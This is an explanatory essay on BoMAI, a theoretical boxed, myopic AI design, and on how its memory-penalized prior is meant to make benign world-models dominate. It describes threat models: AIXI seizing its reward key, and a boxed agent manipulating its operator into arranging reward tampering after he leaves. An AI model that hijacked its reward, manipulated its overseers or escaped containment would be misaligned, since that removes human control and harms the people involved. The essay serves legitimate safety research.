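# Memory-Penalized Priors and Whether Benign World-Models Eventually Dominate

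## What problem is the memory penalty meant to solve?

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is a theoretical design for an agent that learns to do whatever tasks people reward it for and that, in the long run, has no reason to seek power over the world outside its room. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) presented the design at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extended the work for a journal. No computer could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many rival versions of it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter offer it as a solution in principle, like the minimax procedure for playing games, which came before programs that play well.

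Cohen (2019) posted an earlier version, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, online and offered prizes for good criticism. Every version has BoMAI choose among hypotheses about the world and penalizes some hypotheses so that harmless ones rank higher. The 2019 version penalized computing time, but since 2020 the penalty has been on memory. Many of the published objections date from the 2019 discussion and may no longer apply.

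### Bayesian agents

A Bayesian agent assigns a weight to each of its hypotheses about how its environment responds to its actions. BoMAI's hypotheses are world-models, which take the history so far and the agent's next action and give probabilities for the next observation and reward. For BoMAI, an observation is a piece of text and a reward is a number between 0 and 1.

The weights at the outset form the prior. As events come in, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what in fact happened, then rescales so that the weights again sum to one. The new weights form the posterior:

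w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(h)

Here ν is a world-model, h is the history, and ν(h) is the probability ν assigned to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions taken. The sum runs over every model ν′ on the list.

The normalizing sum cancels when two models are compared, so the ratio of their posterior weights is the ratio of their prior weights times the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the history. Suppose one model starts with a hundredth of the other's weight, but at every step assigns probability 0.8 to what happens while the other assigns 0.4. Its relative weight doubles at each step and exceeds the other's after seven steps. If two models instead assign the same probability to every actual event, the ratio stays constant, and the model with the larger prior weight keeps the larger posterior weight however long the history grows.

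At the start of each episode (a fixed number of steps), BoMAI picks the model with the highest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, and plans with that one alone, whereas a full Bayesian agent would average the predictions of all its models. A harmful model with a tenth of the weight therefore has no influence if a harmless one has more, and several harmful models cannot pool their weight, an advantage that Cohen pointed out in the 2019 discussion. But if a harmful model has even slightly more weight than every other model, it controls everything BoMAI does.

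### Description length and the universal prior

The usual way to decide which hypotheses should start with more weight in this line of work comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex a thing is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Similarly, the description length of a world-model is the number of bits needed to specify its program.

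Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from 1964, weights each hypothesis by the length of the program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth as much. Every computable hypothesis gets some weight above zero, so enough evidence can in principle make any of them the most heavily weighted. That generality matters for an agent in a world whose workings nobody can write down in advance.

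Marcus Hutter, one of BoMAI's three authors, built a theoretical agent called AIXI on this basis. AIXI plans for reward over its whole future, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes it dangerous. Under one computable hypothesis, reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so AIXI's experience will likely favour it. If any course of action would then let AIXI take control of that key and keep people away from it for good, AIXI would find it and carry it out, because nothing else yields as much reward. This would happen without any bug, since maximizing reward amounts to hijacking it for an agent with enough options. Steve Omohundro had argued more generally, in 2008, that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal. Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI to be an exception.

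### The room, the episodes and the mentor

BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with one person, the operator, and has no connection to the outside. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator reads it and types back an observation and a reward. The operator can press a button to leave, but the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0 and an empty observation. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" sketches such a room, with a glass box inside two layers of near-vacuum and concrete, and argues that it would let out next to no information during an episode.

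BoMAI maximizes the reward of the current episode and nothing else. This is the "myopic" in its name.

In some episodes, a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses the actions instead of BoMAI. This supplies evidence that BoMAI would otherwise never get. Suppose BoMAI's most probable world-model predicts a reward of 0.2 for a certain kind of research proposal that the operator would score at 0.9. BoMAI will never make such a proposal, so it won't discover the error unless the mentor occasionally makes one. BoMAI's experience constantly tests its on-policy predictions, which are about actions it takes, but its off-policy predictions, which are about actions it does not take, can stay wrong forever.

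Many learning agents do their own exploring, but this one relies on a human mentor to explore. Cohen explained in 2019 that an agent that explores purely to gain information has to try everything, including killing everyone to see whether that raises the reward. The later versions keep the human mentor.

The chance that BoMAI hands an episode to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn from it. BoMAI calculates how far a mentor-led episode would, on average, shift its posterior over world-models and over models of the mentor's behavior. It multiplies this expected information gain by a constant and caps the result at 1 to get the exploration probability. The prior contains only finite uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the sum of the squared exploration probabilities over all episodes has a finite expectation, which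 means the exploration probability falls to zero. They also prove that if the prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, BoMAI comes to earn at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

### Why influence outside the room should be worthless

The case for safety starts from the physical setup. The door stays shut during an episode, so BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, after he leaves. By then the episode is over and he has entered all its rewards. Any power that BoMAI gained outside would come too late to increase the current episode's reward, which is all that BoMAI maximizes. AIXI maximizes reward over its whole future, so it has good reason to seek such power.

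None of this protects the operator. BoMAI is rewarded for answers that seem good to him, whether or not they are, and it might earn more reward by manipulating him. The 2019 version called the agent "benign". Wei Dai, one of the critics to whom Cohen awarded a prize, objected that the word was too favorable for an agent that would hack its operator's mind for maximum reward if it could. Dai also worried about side effects, such as an operator leaving the room with a dangerously persuasive idea. Later papers call the agent "unambitious", which is a weaker claim. Dai's objection applies to every version, since penalizing hypotheses about the outside world does not change what earns reward inside the room. Cohen replied that BoMAI at least would not choose its words for their effect on the outside world, and that people can keep adjusting a system whose failures are not catastrophic.

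The argument from the setup is also incomplete, because it shows only that outside influence is in fact useless to BoMAI. BoMAI acts on its most probable world-model, so that model must also represent outside influence as useless. The authors prove that the model's predictions approach the truth for the actions BoMAI chooses and those the mentor would choose. They prove nothing about its predictions for other actions.

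### Two models of where the reward comes from

The authors found a gap in their claim that an episode's rewards are set in stone when the door opens. The rewards are "set in silicon", because the operator's number is stored in a computer's memory, where somebody can still change it.

An entered-reward world-model predicts the number that the operator types. A stored-reward world-model predicts the number that the computer's memory will hold later, after any changes that happen once the operator has left the room. If nobody ever tampers with the memory, the two numbers are always the same. Both models are computable, so both are on BoMAI's list, and both can fit the record perfectly.

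They part ways over an unusual sort of action. Suppose that BoMAI can either give an ordinary answer to the operator's question or give an answer crafted so that the operator, after leaving, will set in motion some process that ends with the cell being overwritten. The operator thinks less of the crafted answer, because it serves his question badly. With made-up numbers, the predicted rewards might look like this:

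| Action | Entered-reward model | Stored-reward model | Taken so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | In every episode |
| Answer that leads the operator to arrange tampering after he leaves | 0.3 | 1.0 | Never |

An agent that plans with the entered-reward model compares 0.6 with 0.3 and gives the ordinary answer. An agent that plans with the stored-reward model compares 0.6 with 1.0 and tries to recruit the operator. The second agent has a reason to influence the outside world, even though the room is sealed and the agent cares about only one episode.

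The evidence does not help to choose between the models, because both assign the same probabilities to the rewards that follow ordinary answers. If the prior sets the ratio of their weights at 51 to 49, it is still 51 to 49 after BoMAI and its mentor have given a million such answers. The models disagree only in the second row of the table, which is off-policy, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

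Informally, a world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. The formal definition, which has to say what it means for a program to model something in the real world, comes with the theorem. The entered-reward model is benign, but the stored-reward model is not, because its reward depends on the memory cell, which the episode's actions can change by influencing what the operator does outside.

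### Would trial and error be enough?

A commenter in the 2019 discussion doubted that the prior needed a memory penalty. If the stored-reward model ever had the most weight, BoMAI would test it by acting on it. BoMAI would give the crafted answer and expect a reward of 1.0. If the tampering then failed to happen, the recorded reward would be 0.3, and the stored-reward model would lose weight. After a finite number of these losses, the entered-reward model would overtake it permanently and the attempts to tamper would stop, so a theorem about eventual behavior would not need the penalty.

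Cohen agreed that this could produce an eventual guarantee, but he did not want the guarantee to depend on dangerous behaviour along the way. He wanted the predictions about untried actions to become accurate without anyone taking those actions. The commenter replied that the theorem established less than this, and suspected that other models similar to the stored-reward model could still cause problems.

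The objection also applies to the versions with a memory penalty, because they still use Bayesian updating and plan with the most probable model. It seems right as a claim about limiting behaviour, but it is a poor reason to rely on experience to settle the matter, because it assumes that tampering fails. A successful attempt would put a 1.0 in the record, as the stored-reward model predicted, and so would be evidence for that model. It would also take BoMAI outside the scope of the safety proof, which assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. There is therefore good reason to use a prior that makes the benign model more probable than the stored-reward model before BoMAI first tries to tamper.

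### What the prior has to do

The universal prior does not guarantee this. The two models are almost identical, since both include the same room, operator and computer. They differ in which number they use as the reward, and specifying the memory cell might take a few bits more or fewer than specifying the operator's keystrokes. Because the rest of the program is the same, those few bits would determine whether BoMAI tries to recruit its operator.

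The 2019 paper dealt with the problem partly by physical means. The operator passed through an antechamber that was supposed to make him forget the episode before he went out, and the prior penalized slow world-models. The 2020 paper dropped the antechamber and rebuilt the prior around a different asymmetry between the two models, one of timing. The stored-reward model has to output a reward during the episode, but the value of that reward depends on what happens after the episode ends. It must therefore work out in advance how the operator leaves, what he sets in motion and how the cell changes, while also tracking events in the room. The entered-reward model only has to track the room during the episode, so it can treat the outside world as frozen and update it between episodes.

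Cohen and colleagues therefore add a memory penalty, which lowers the prior weight of each world-model according to the working memory it uses during an episode. (This is the memory used by the program making the predictions, not the cell that holds the reward.) Memory used between episodes is not penalized. If keeping track of the outside world during an episode takes extra memory, a severe enough penalty will give the entered-reward model more weight than the stored-reward model without BoMAI having to try the second action.

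## How does the prior charge for memory, and why memory rather than time?

To penalize world-models for memory, the prior needs a measure of memory that applies to all of them. Cohen and colleagues therefore write every world-model as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and one or more tapes divided into cells, with a head over one cell of each tape. At each step, a finite list of rules determines what the machine writes, which heads move and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbols under the heads. The list of all such machines includes a perfectly accurate model of the world if a computer with a supply of random numbers could simulate the world.

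### A machine with two phases

The 2020 design has five tapes:

| Tape | What it holds | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tape | BoMAI's actions, in order | Head reads and moves only to the right | The head's next move starts an episode |
| Noise tape | Endless fair coin tosses | Head reads and moves only to the right | Same |
| Output tape | Observations and rewards, in binary | Head writes and moves only to the right | Head cannot move or write |
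| Bounded tape | ℓ cells of working memory | Head reads, writes and moves both ways | Same |
| Unbounded tape | Unlimited working memory | Head cannot move | Head reads, writes and moves both ways |

The machine reads an action, computes, and writes some bits on the output tape. When the action head moves on, a fixed code translates the bits written since its last move into one observation and one reward. Because of the coin tosses, the same actions can lead to different outputs. A world-model gives a series of observations and rewards the probability that its machine writes that series when those actions are on the action tape. If a machine never moves its action head again, then for every remaining step it predicts a reward of 0 and a special observation that the operator cannot enter.

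The one-way heads stop the machine from using the other tapes as memory that the prior doesn't penalize. A machine that could rewind the action tape could re-read an old action instead of storing it, and a machine that could read its own output could use the output tape to store intermediate results.

The machine starts in the phase between episodes, with its action head on a dummy symbol. When the action head moves to the first real action, an episode begins and the head on the unbounded tape stops wherever it is. During the episode, the machine has ℓ cells to work with. If the rules would move the head on the bounded tape past the end, it stays in place. After m actions, where m is the number of steps in an episode, the next move of the action head returns the machine to the phase between episodes. There it can compute for any length of time with unlimited memory, but it cannot output anything.

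A model of the room can run on ℓ cells because nothing crosses the walls while the door is shut. Suppose an operator is in the room from two o'clock to three. Nothing that happens outside during that hour can affect what he types, so an accurate model can simulate the outside world later. At two o'clock, the model has the state of the outside world on its unbounded tape and the state of the room on its bounded tape. For the next hour, it updates only the room. When the episode ends, it runs the outside world forward from two to three, simulates the operator leaving with any effect the episode had on his thinking, and follows the consequences until the next episode starts. Then it writes the new state of the room on the bounded tape.

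In such a model, the outside world does not change until BoMAI has collected its last reward of the episode, so an agent that plans with the model has no reason to interfere with that world.

The stored-reward model cannot postpone its simulation of the outside world, so it needs bounded tape for that as well as for the room.

The unbounded tape lets BoMAI's list of world-models include the true environment. What an operator brings into the next episode can depend in complicated ways on the last episode's effects outside the room, and no fixed amount of memory is certain to be enough to model this. The room itself has only finitely many possible configurations, so a finite tape can track it.

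### The weight β^ℓ

Every machine appears on the list many times, once for each length of bounded tape. Cohen and colleagues number the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the world-model that machine number k computes with ℓ cells a prior weight of

w(ν) ∝ β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

Each extra cell multiplies the weight by β, so a smaller β penalizes memory more. The weight must also depend on k, because the total would be infinite if infinitely many machines had the same weight. The 2020 paper does not specify this dependence. It requires only that the prior have finite entropy, meaning finite uncertainty, which its exploration result relies on.

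Suppose tracking the room takes 3 cells, tracking the outside world takes 2 more, and β is 1/4. The entered-reward model uses 3 cells, so the memory penalty gives it a weight of (1/4)³ = 1/64. The stored-reward model uses 5 cells, so its weight is (1/4)⁵ = 1/1024. The entered-reward model's weight is 16 times as large, entirely because of the 2 extra cells. If the room took 3 million cells, both weights would be tiny, but their ratio would still be 16.

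The part of the weight that depends on k can reverse this. Suppose each extra bit of description length halves the weight, as in the universal prior. One extra cell then lowers the weight as much as two extra bits of program, so the stored-reward model's two extra cells divide its weight by 16. If its program were three bits shorter, it would gain a factor of 8, and the entered-reward model would still lead by 2 to 1. If its program were five bits shorter, it would gain a factor of 32 and lead by 2 to 1. In that case, a harsher memory penalty of β = 1/16 would divide its weight by 256 for the two extra cells, which would put the entered-reward model ahead by 8 to 1.

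The memory penalty does not stop BoMAI from learning, because the prior applies it once, while evidence accumulates over every episode. A crude one-cell model starts with 16 times the weight of the three-cell model, but it loses that lead after four steps if the three-cell model assigns twice as much probability to what happens at each step.

In 2019, a commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* noticed that the time penalty worked this way too, and doubted that changing β could make much difference to safety if accuracy always outweighed the penalty eventually. Cohen's answer, which also applies to the memory penalty, was that the penalty only had to outweigh differences in description length between equally accurate models, not accuracy itself.

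### The 2019 version charged for time

BoMAI's prior went through four versions in about two years:

| Version | What the prior charges for | What else sets the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | Computation steps per episode | Length of the shortest program that outputs the machine's description |
| May 2019 | Computation steps per episode | Number of states in the machine |
| 2020 | Cells of bounded tape | Unspecified |
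| 2021 | Cells of bounded tape, plus the logarithm of the number of states | Number of states in the machine |

The 2019 versions used a kind of speed prior, which gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its program is and the longer it takes to run. The idea grew out of a variant of algorithmic information theory, notably investigated by Leonid Levin, concerned with whether a short program can produce a string quickly. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a prior based on it in 2002, and Filan, Leike and Hutter improved the prior in 2016. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues described their own prior as part of this line of work, with a limit on memory instead of time. Other researchers had already studied memory-limited information theory, but BoMAI needed a prior based on it.

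Cohen could not use an existing speed prior unchanged. As he explained in the 2019 discussion, it gives probability zero to every infinite sequence, so a true environment that runs forever gets no weight. An agent that averages over all its hypotheses still predicts surprisingly well, but one that relies on its single most probable hypothesis does well only if the true environment has some weight to begin with. As far as Cohen could tell, the results failed for an agent that combined a speed prior with a single most probable model. He therefore penalized the number of steps per episode. An environment that runs forever then keeps a positive weight, as long as some fixed number of steps is enough for each episode.

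Penalizing computation steps does little to separate the entered-reward model from the stored-reward model. To predict the next episode accurately, the entered-reward model also has to compute what the operator does after he leaves. It does so later than the stored-reward model, but each step adds the same penalty whenever the machine takes it.

This is why the 2019 setup needed a room that erased the operator's memory. The amnesia created two mutually exclusive futures, one in which the operator remembered the episode and one in which he did not. A harmful model would use steps to compute a future that did not happen. Under the Useless Computation Assumption, this work could never be perfectly useful for predicting the actual future, so another program could use fewer steps to make the same predictions about what happened.

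David Krueger won one of Cohen's prizes for raising a doubt about this assumption. An accurate model has to simulate the operator's thinking, including his expectations about what will happen after he leaves, and some of that work might be reusable for simulating the events themselves. Cohen replied that the operator would not imagine everything that mattered for later episodes, so some of the work would still be wasted. He wanted to derive the assumption from a more general principle, that the fastest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating another that is incompatible with it, but he could not find a way to formalize this. Another commenter suspected that the principle was false in general, because in a fractal world every detail of one course of events might recur somewhere within the other.

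The safety argument also rested on the Natural Prior Assumption, which required the prior to measure description length in a language where models with strange exceptions come out longer than straightforward ones. One commenter called this the "no grue assumption", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Roughly, a thing is "grue" if it is green up to a certain date and blue afterwards. In English, "green" is the simple word and "grue" needs a definition, but in another language it could be the other way round. When the commenter asked whether a suitable language existed, Cohen proposed English, which can describe any Turing machine, however laboriously, and is very good for describing events that arise from human civilization.

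### Christiano's lookup table

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found a more basic problem with the spring 2019 prior, and Cohen awarded him $90 for it. The prior first gave each machine a weight based on the shortest program that outputs the machine's description, then penalized the machine for the steps it took in each episode. But the program that outputs the description could run for as long as necessary without penalty.

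Christiano assumed that the true model takes at least 10^15 steps per episode, since it has to simulate a human throughout. He set β at 0.999, which he thought was much too lenient. The time penalty then multiplies the true model's weight by 0.999 to the power 10^15, or about exp(−10^12). A program would need more than 10^12 extra bits of length to lose as much weight.

A program could simulate physics for the first N episodes under every possible sequence of actions and observations, put the resulting predictions into a table, and output the description of a machine with the table built in. That machine is enormous but fast, because during an episode it only has to look up the next answer. The program that generates it is hardly longer than a program for physics alone, since it needs a fixed number of extra bits for the instructions that build the table and some more to specify N.

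The lookup table therefore avoids nearly all of the time penalty in exchange for the extra bits needed to describe N. This description can be very short even when N is very large, since ten to the power of ten to the power of ten takes only a few symbols to write. How long the tables can continue to dominate depends on how large a number a program of about 10^12 bits can specify.

The busy-beaver function BB(n) is the largest number that any program of at most n bits can output before it halts. It eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate. Suppose some computable function f stayed at or above it. A program containing n could then calculate f(n) and output f(n) + 1. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the whole program would be shorter than n bits. Yet it would output a number larger than BB(n), which contradicts the definition.

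Each table covers only N episodes, after which its machine stops predicting well, but a machine with a larger N can replace it. This can continue as long as some program shorter than about 10^12 bits specifies a number larger than the count of episodes so far. Christiano concluded that the time penalty would have no effect until the number of episodes exceeded BB(10^12).

A theorem about the limit is compatible with this, because BB(10^12) is finite. But for any number of episodes that anybody could run, BoMAI would be choosing among lookup tables. A table of stored rewards is as fast to use as a table of entered rewards, so a time penalty would not favor the harmless one.

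Cohen accepted the objection. He had realized that the first-stage program would do as much of the work as possible in advance, but had not noticed how bad the consequences were before the limit. His first suggestion was to charge for time in the first stage as well, by giving each machine description s the weight

Σ 2^(−|p|) · β^(c·T(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p that output s, |p| is the length of p in bits, T(p) is its running time, and c is a constant. If BoMAI has A possible actions at each of m steps, a complete table for d episodes has to cover A^(md) sequences of actions. Even a tiny c, a little above 1/A^(md), would then make such a table expensive. If a program could somehow predict BoMAI's actions at no cost, it would need only one path through the table, and c would have to be above 1/d. When asked for numbers, Cohen suggested β = 0.9 and c = 1/20, which by this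 second estimate would leave about 20 episodes without an effective time charge.

Someone pointed out in reply that such a program would also have to predict every random event in BoMAI's observations. Cohen called this good news, but he did not want to rely on anything that would fail if the world were deterministic.

The May 2019 version used a simpler weight, based on the number of states in the machine. A table for many episodes needs a vast number of states, so it gets a low weight even if a short program can generate them. Cohen had earlier seen a drawback in favoring machines with few states. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program, needs only a few. If it reads its program from the noise tape, it amounts to a mixture of all the other hypotheses. It could then become the most probable world-model, which would defeat the purpose of planning with a single hypothesis.

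### From time to memory

The lookup-table objection does not explain the switch from time to memory, because counting states had already answered it. In a February 2020 note on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen called the new prior "totally different, and much better". It made the amnesia room unnecessary and the two 2019 assumptions obsolete. The safety argument came to depend instead on the Space Requirements Assumption, which says that every non-benign, sufficiently accurate world-model uses more bounded tape than μ, a perfectly accurate world-model.

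Memory suits the problem better than time because a machine can reuse memory, while steps only add up. A machine that simulates the room and then the outside world takes as many steps as one that mixes the two tasks. But once a machine has finished with the room, it can overwrite the memory it used for it. If it must simulate the outside world before then, it has to hold both at once. A memory penalty therefore depends on when the machine does its work, and the stored-reward and entered-reward models differ in that timing.

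Penalizing only the steps taken during an episode would also make the timing matter, but it would bring back the lookup table. If the machine could still read its unlimited tape during an episode, it could fill that tape with answers beforehand and find the right one quickly.

A time penalty also weighs heavily on the true model. A commenter asked in 2019 what would happen if the real world was quantum mechanical, since simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer seems to take exponentially many steps. The true model might then start with so little weight that BoMAI could never receive enough evidence to make it the most probable. Cohen agreed that this was bad, though it made no difference to the theorems. A memory penalty looks better in the textbook case, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum circuit by adding up its possible histories one at a time, which takes exponential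 time but only modest memory. The advantage is less clear for a room whose quantum state the machine must store when the episode begins.

### Does the lookup table survive?

In the 2020 machine, a table on the unbounded tape is useless during an episode because the head cannot move along it. But the machine could prepare a smaller table between episodes and copy it to the bounded tape. It would toss its coins in advance and store one answer for every sequence of actions BoMAI might take in the next episode.

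Suppose that there are two possible actions and that each answer fits in one cell. An episode of m steps then needs 2 + 4 + … + 2^m cells, which comes to 2^(m+1) − 2. Simulating the room still takes 3 cells, however long the episode is. With β = 1/4, and ignoring any cells needed to keep the place in the table, the weights are:

| Steps in an episode | Cells for the table | Weight of the table | Weight of the room simulation |
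|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/4096 | 1/64 |
| 10 | 2046 | 1/4^2046 | 1/64 |

A table of rewards can still win if episodes are very short and there are very few actions. This would be dangerous, because a table of stored rewards takes exactly as many cells as a table of entered rewards. The machine would simulate the outside world entirely between episodes, when memory is free, so the prior would penalize both tables equally.

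BoMAI's actions, however, are pieces of text. An alphabet of 27 characters allows about 10^143 messages of 100 characters, so a table for even a single step would need that many cells, far more than any simulation of a room should need.

The table can also be part of the machine's rules, as it was in Christiano's example. The 2020 prior does not determine the penalty for this, because β^ℓ penalizes only tape and the dependence on k is open. If machines were weighted as they were in spring 2019, a short program could again generate an enormous machine that needs almost no tape, and the busy-beaver problem would return with memory in place of time.

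In their 2021 article, Cohen and colleagues specify the missing part. They define the space that a world-model uses as

Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂ S,

where S is the number of states in its machine. A machine can also hold information in its current state, and doubling the number of states is worth as much as one more binary cell. A machine with 8 states and 4 cells therefore has the same Space, 7, as one with 16 states and 3 cells. The prior weight is

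w(ν) ∝ β^Space(ν) / (S² · N_S),

where N_S is the number of different machines with S states. Dividing by N_S spreads the weight for each size evenly over all machines of that size, and dividing by S² helps to keep the total finite. The authors prove that this prior has finite entropy.

They also suggest a more general use for the prior. Without the two phases, the action tape, and the unbounded tape, one could pick a machine at random according to the prior, give it random coin tosses, and ask how likely its output is to begin with a given string. The logarithm of one over that probability would measure the string's complexity for machines with limited memory.

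N_S grows at least exponentially with S, so the prior penalizes a table that is part of the rules by at least about one bit per state. Suppose BoMAI has ten possible actions and ten steps per episode, and the table needs one state per entry. A table for N episodes then has at least 10^(10N) states. If the memory penalty on the room simulation is equivalent to 10^12 bits, about the size of the time penalty in Christiano's example, a table for one episode could still beat the simulation, but a table for two episodes could not, because it has at least 10^20 states. Under the spring 2019 prior, tables would have kept beating the simulation until BB(10^12) episodes had passed.

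A harsher β increases the simulation's penalty and leaves the penalty due to N_S unchanged, so it favors the tables, but only slowly. Even if the simulation's penalty rose to 10^28 bits, roughly one for each atom in a human body, a table for three episodes would still be penalized more. The universal machine that worried Cohen in 2019 also has few states, but its total penalty is no longer small. During an episode it has to store the program it is running in cells of the bounded tape, and the prior penalizes it for those cells.

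## What does the theorem prove, and how small must β be?

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that if every harmful, accurate world-model needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one, a severe enough memory penalty will probably make BoMAI plan with harmless models from some episode onward. The proof is short, but the definitions are harder because a world-model is only a program that turns actions into observations and rewards, and none of its parts is labelled "operator" or "memory cell".

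### When is a world-model benign?

The informal definition of "benign" can't be right as it stands, because events in the world do not cause the output of a program that BoMAI is merely considering. Cohen and colleagues point this out and therefore match the program's rewards with something real.

A real-world feature F assigns a number between 0 and 1 to some states of the world and may be undefined for others. An example is the reward the operator has typed since BoMAI's last action. F is properly timed if it is defined at least once between each action and the next, whatever BoMAI does. F₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ is the first value F takes after the action at step j of episode i.

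A world-model ν models F if, for every sequence of actions and every step,

distribution of the reward r₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ in ν = distribution of F₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ in the real world,

when BoMAI takes the same actions in both. This covers actions that BoMAI will never take. If ν models F, then an agent that maximizes reward according to ν is maximizing F in the real world.

ν is benign if it models some feature F such that F₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ does not causally descend from any outside-world feature that causally descends from the actions of episode i.

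The entered-reward model passes this test because the operator types the number before the door opens. The number can still depend on the outside world. It might reflect a newspaper the operator read that morning or something BoMAI told him in an earlier episode, since the test considers only the outside effects of the current episode. The stored-reward model is meant to fail because the cell's final contents depend on what the operator does after he leaves.

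In their 2021 article, Cohen and colleagues keep these definitions almost word for word but add that a non-benign model may not model anything recognizable, so "non-benign" also covers some models that are merely strange.

Taken literally, the definition also lets some harmful models through. Suppose physics is deterministic and each episode has one step. The state of the world just after BoMAI's action, which includes the operator's brain, already determines what number the memory cell will hold when the next episode starts. A forecast of that number from the present state counts as a feature, because it assigns a number to a state of the world. Its value doesn't descend from anything the operator does outside, because he hasn't left yet. The stored-reward model matches this forecast exactly, so the definition classifies it as benign, since matching one suitable feature is enough.

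The definition therefore needs a restriction that excludes forecasts. Cohen and colleagues do not supply one, and they set aside the question of what a state of the world is. A restriction could also exclude too much. If only a few natural features count, a harmless model with odd predictions about untried actions may match none of them and so count as non-benign. If that model also needed less memory than μ, the assumption behind the theorem would be false. The rest of the argument requires a class of features between these extremes.

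### The Space Requirements Assumption

The assumption applies only to world-models that predict well. ν is ε-accurate on-policy after episode i if

d( P^π_μ(· | h₍<ᵢ₎), P^π_ν(· | h₍<ᵢ₎) ) ≤ ε.

Here h₍<ᵢ₎ is the history before episode i, π is the policy, and P^π_ν gives the probabilities of future events when π chooses the actions and ν produces the observations and rewards. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same event, including events that concern the whole infinite future.

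This standard is very strict. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.5 and a model puts it at 0.501. The model is off by only 0.001 on each toss, but over infinitely many tosses the share of heads is certain to approach 0.5, and the model gives this a probability of zero. The distance is therefore 1, the largest possible. However, the standard covers only the actions that π takes, so a model can meet it while being wrong about all other actions.

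The Space Requirements Assumption is then:

*For sufficiently small ε, with probability 1, for every episode i, every world-model that is non-benign and ε-accurate on-policy after i uses more space than μ.*

In the 2020 paper, space means the length ℓ of the bounded tape. The 2021 article uses the same wording, but space also includes the logarithm of the number of machine states. Cohen and colleagues do not prove the assumption, and they offer only preliminary evidence for it.

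The strict standard of accuracy makes the assumption easier to believe because it covers fewer models, but it leaves out an important group. A model that predicts perfectly for a thousand episodes and then goes badly wrong is not ε-accurate even before it fails, so the assumption puts no lower limit on its memory.

Many machines can compute the true environment, and μ can be any of them. The assumption is most plausible if μ is the one that uses the least memory, since harmful models then have the lowest memory use to exceed.

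### Lemma 1: heavy models lose

Lemma 1 (Lemma 4 in the 2021 article) concerns memory alone. Write ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ for the most probable world-model at the start of episode i. Then

lim₍β→0₎ inf_π P^π_μ [ there is an i₀ such that Space(ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ Space(μ) for all i > i₀ ] = 1.

For any probability below 1, a small enough β makes it at least that likely that, from some episode onward, BoMAI never plans with a model that uses more memory than μ. The "inf" means that this holds even for the policy that makes it least likely.

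To prove it, call a world-model heavy if it uses more memory than μ. Lump all the heavy models into one model, ρ, which averages their predictions in proportion to their prior weights, and let W be their total prior weight. Now suppose that some heavy model is the most probable one after a history h. Its prior weight times the probability it gave to h is then at least as large as the same product for μ. Since ρ includes that heavy model and all the others,

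W · ρ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h), and so ρ(h)/μ(h) ≥ w(μ)/W.

Call the number on the right c. A heavy model can lead only when the likelihood ratio ρ(h)/μ(h) is at least c.

A betting argument shows how unlikely that is. A gambler starts with $1 and uses ρ to bet on each observation and reward. The bookmaker's odds are the true probabilities. Each event multiplies the gambler's money by the probability that ρ gave it, divided by its true probability, so after h he has ρ(h)/μ(h) dollars. The bets are fair, so no strategy can raise his average above $1. If his chance of ever reaching c dollars were greater than 1/c, he could stop when he got there and average more than $1. His chance is therefore at most 1/c.

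Every heavy model's weight has at least one more factor of β than μ's, so W shrinks relative to w(μ) as β decreases. This makes c grow without limit and 1/c fall to zero, which proves the lemma.

Cohen and colleagues apply a version of this bound to the event that the ratio reaches c infinitely often, which is enough for a result about the limit. But the probability that the ratio reaches c even once is also at most 1/c. So with probability at least 1 − 1/c, no heavy model is the most probable one in any episode, including the first.

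### The Eventual Benignity Theorem

Let π^B be BoMAI's actual policy, including the episodes in which the mentor acts. The theorem is that, given the Space Requirements Assumption,

lim₍β→0₎ P^{π^B}_μ [ there is an i₀ such that ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is benign for all i > i₀ ] = 1.

The proof has three steps.

1. From some episode onward, the most probable world-model is ε-accurate on-policy, with probability 1. This comes from Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, who proved it for any countable list of models that includes the true one. He did not have to assume that the data are independent or that the process behind them stays the same over time, which matters here because BoMAI's world changes with everything BoMAI does.
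2. From some episode onward, the most probable world-model uses no more memory than μ. By Lemma 1, the probability of this approaches 1 as β shrinks.
3. Take any episode after both of these points and suppose that its most probable model is non-benign. The model is ε-accurate, so by the Space Requirements Assumption it uses more memory than μ. This contradicts step 2, so the model must be benign.

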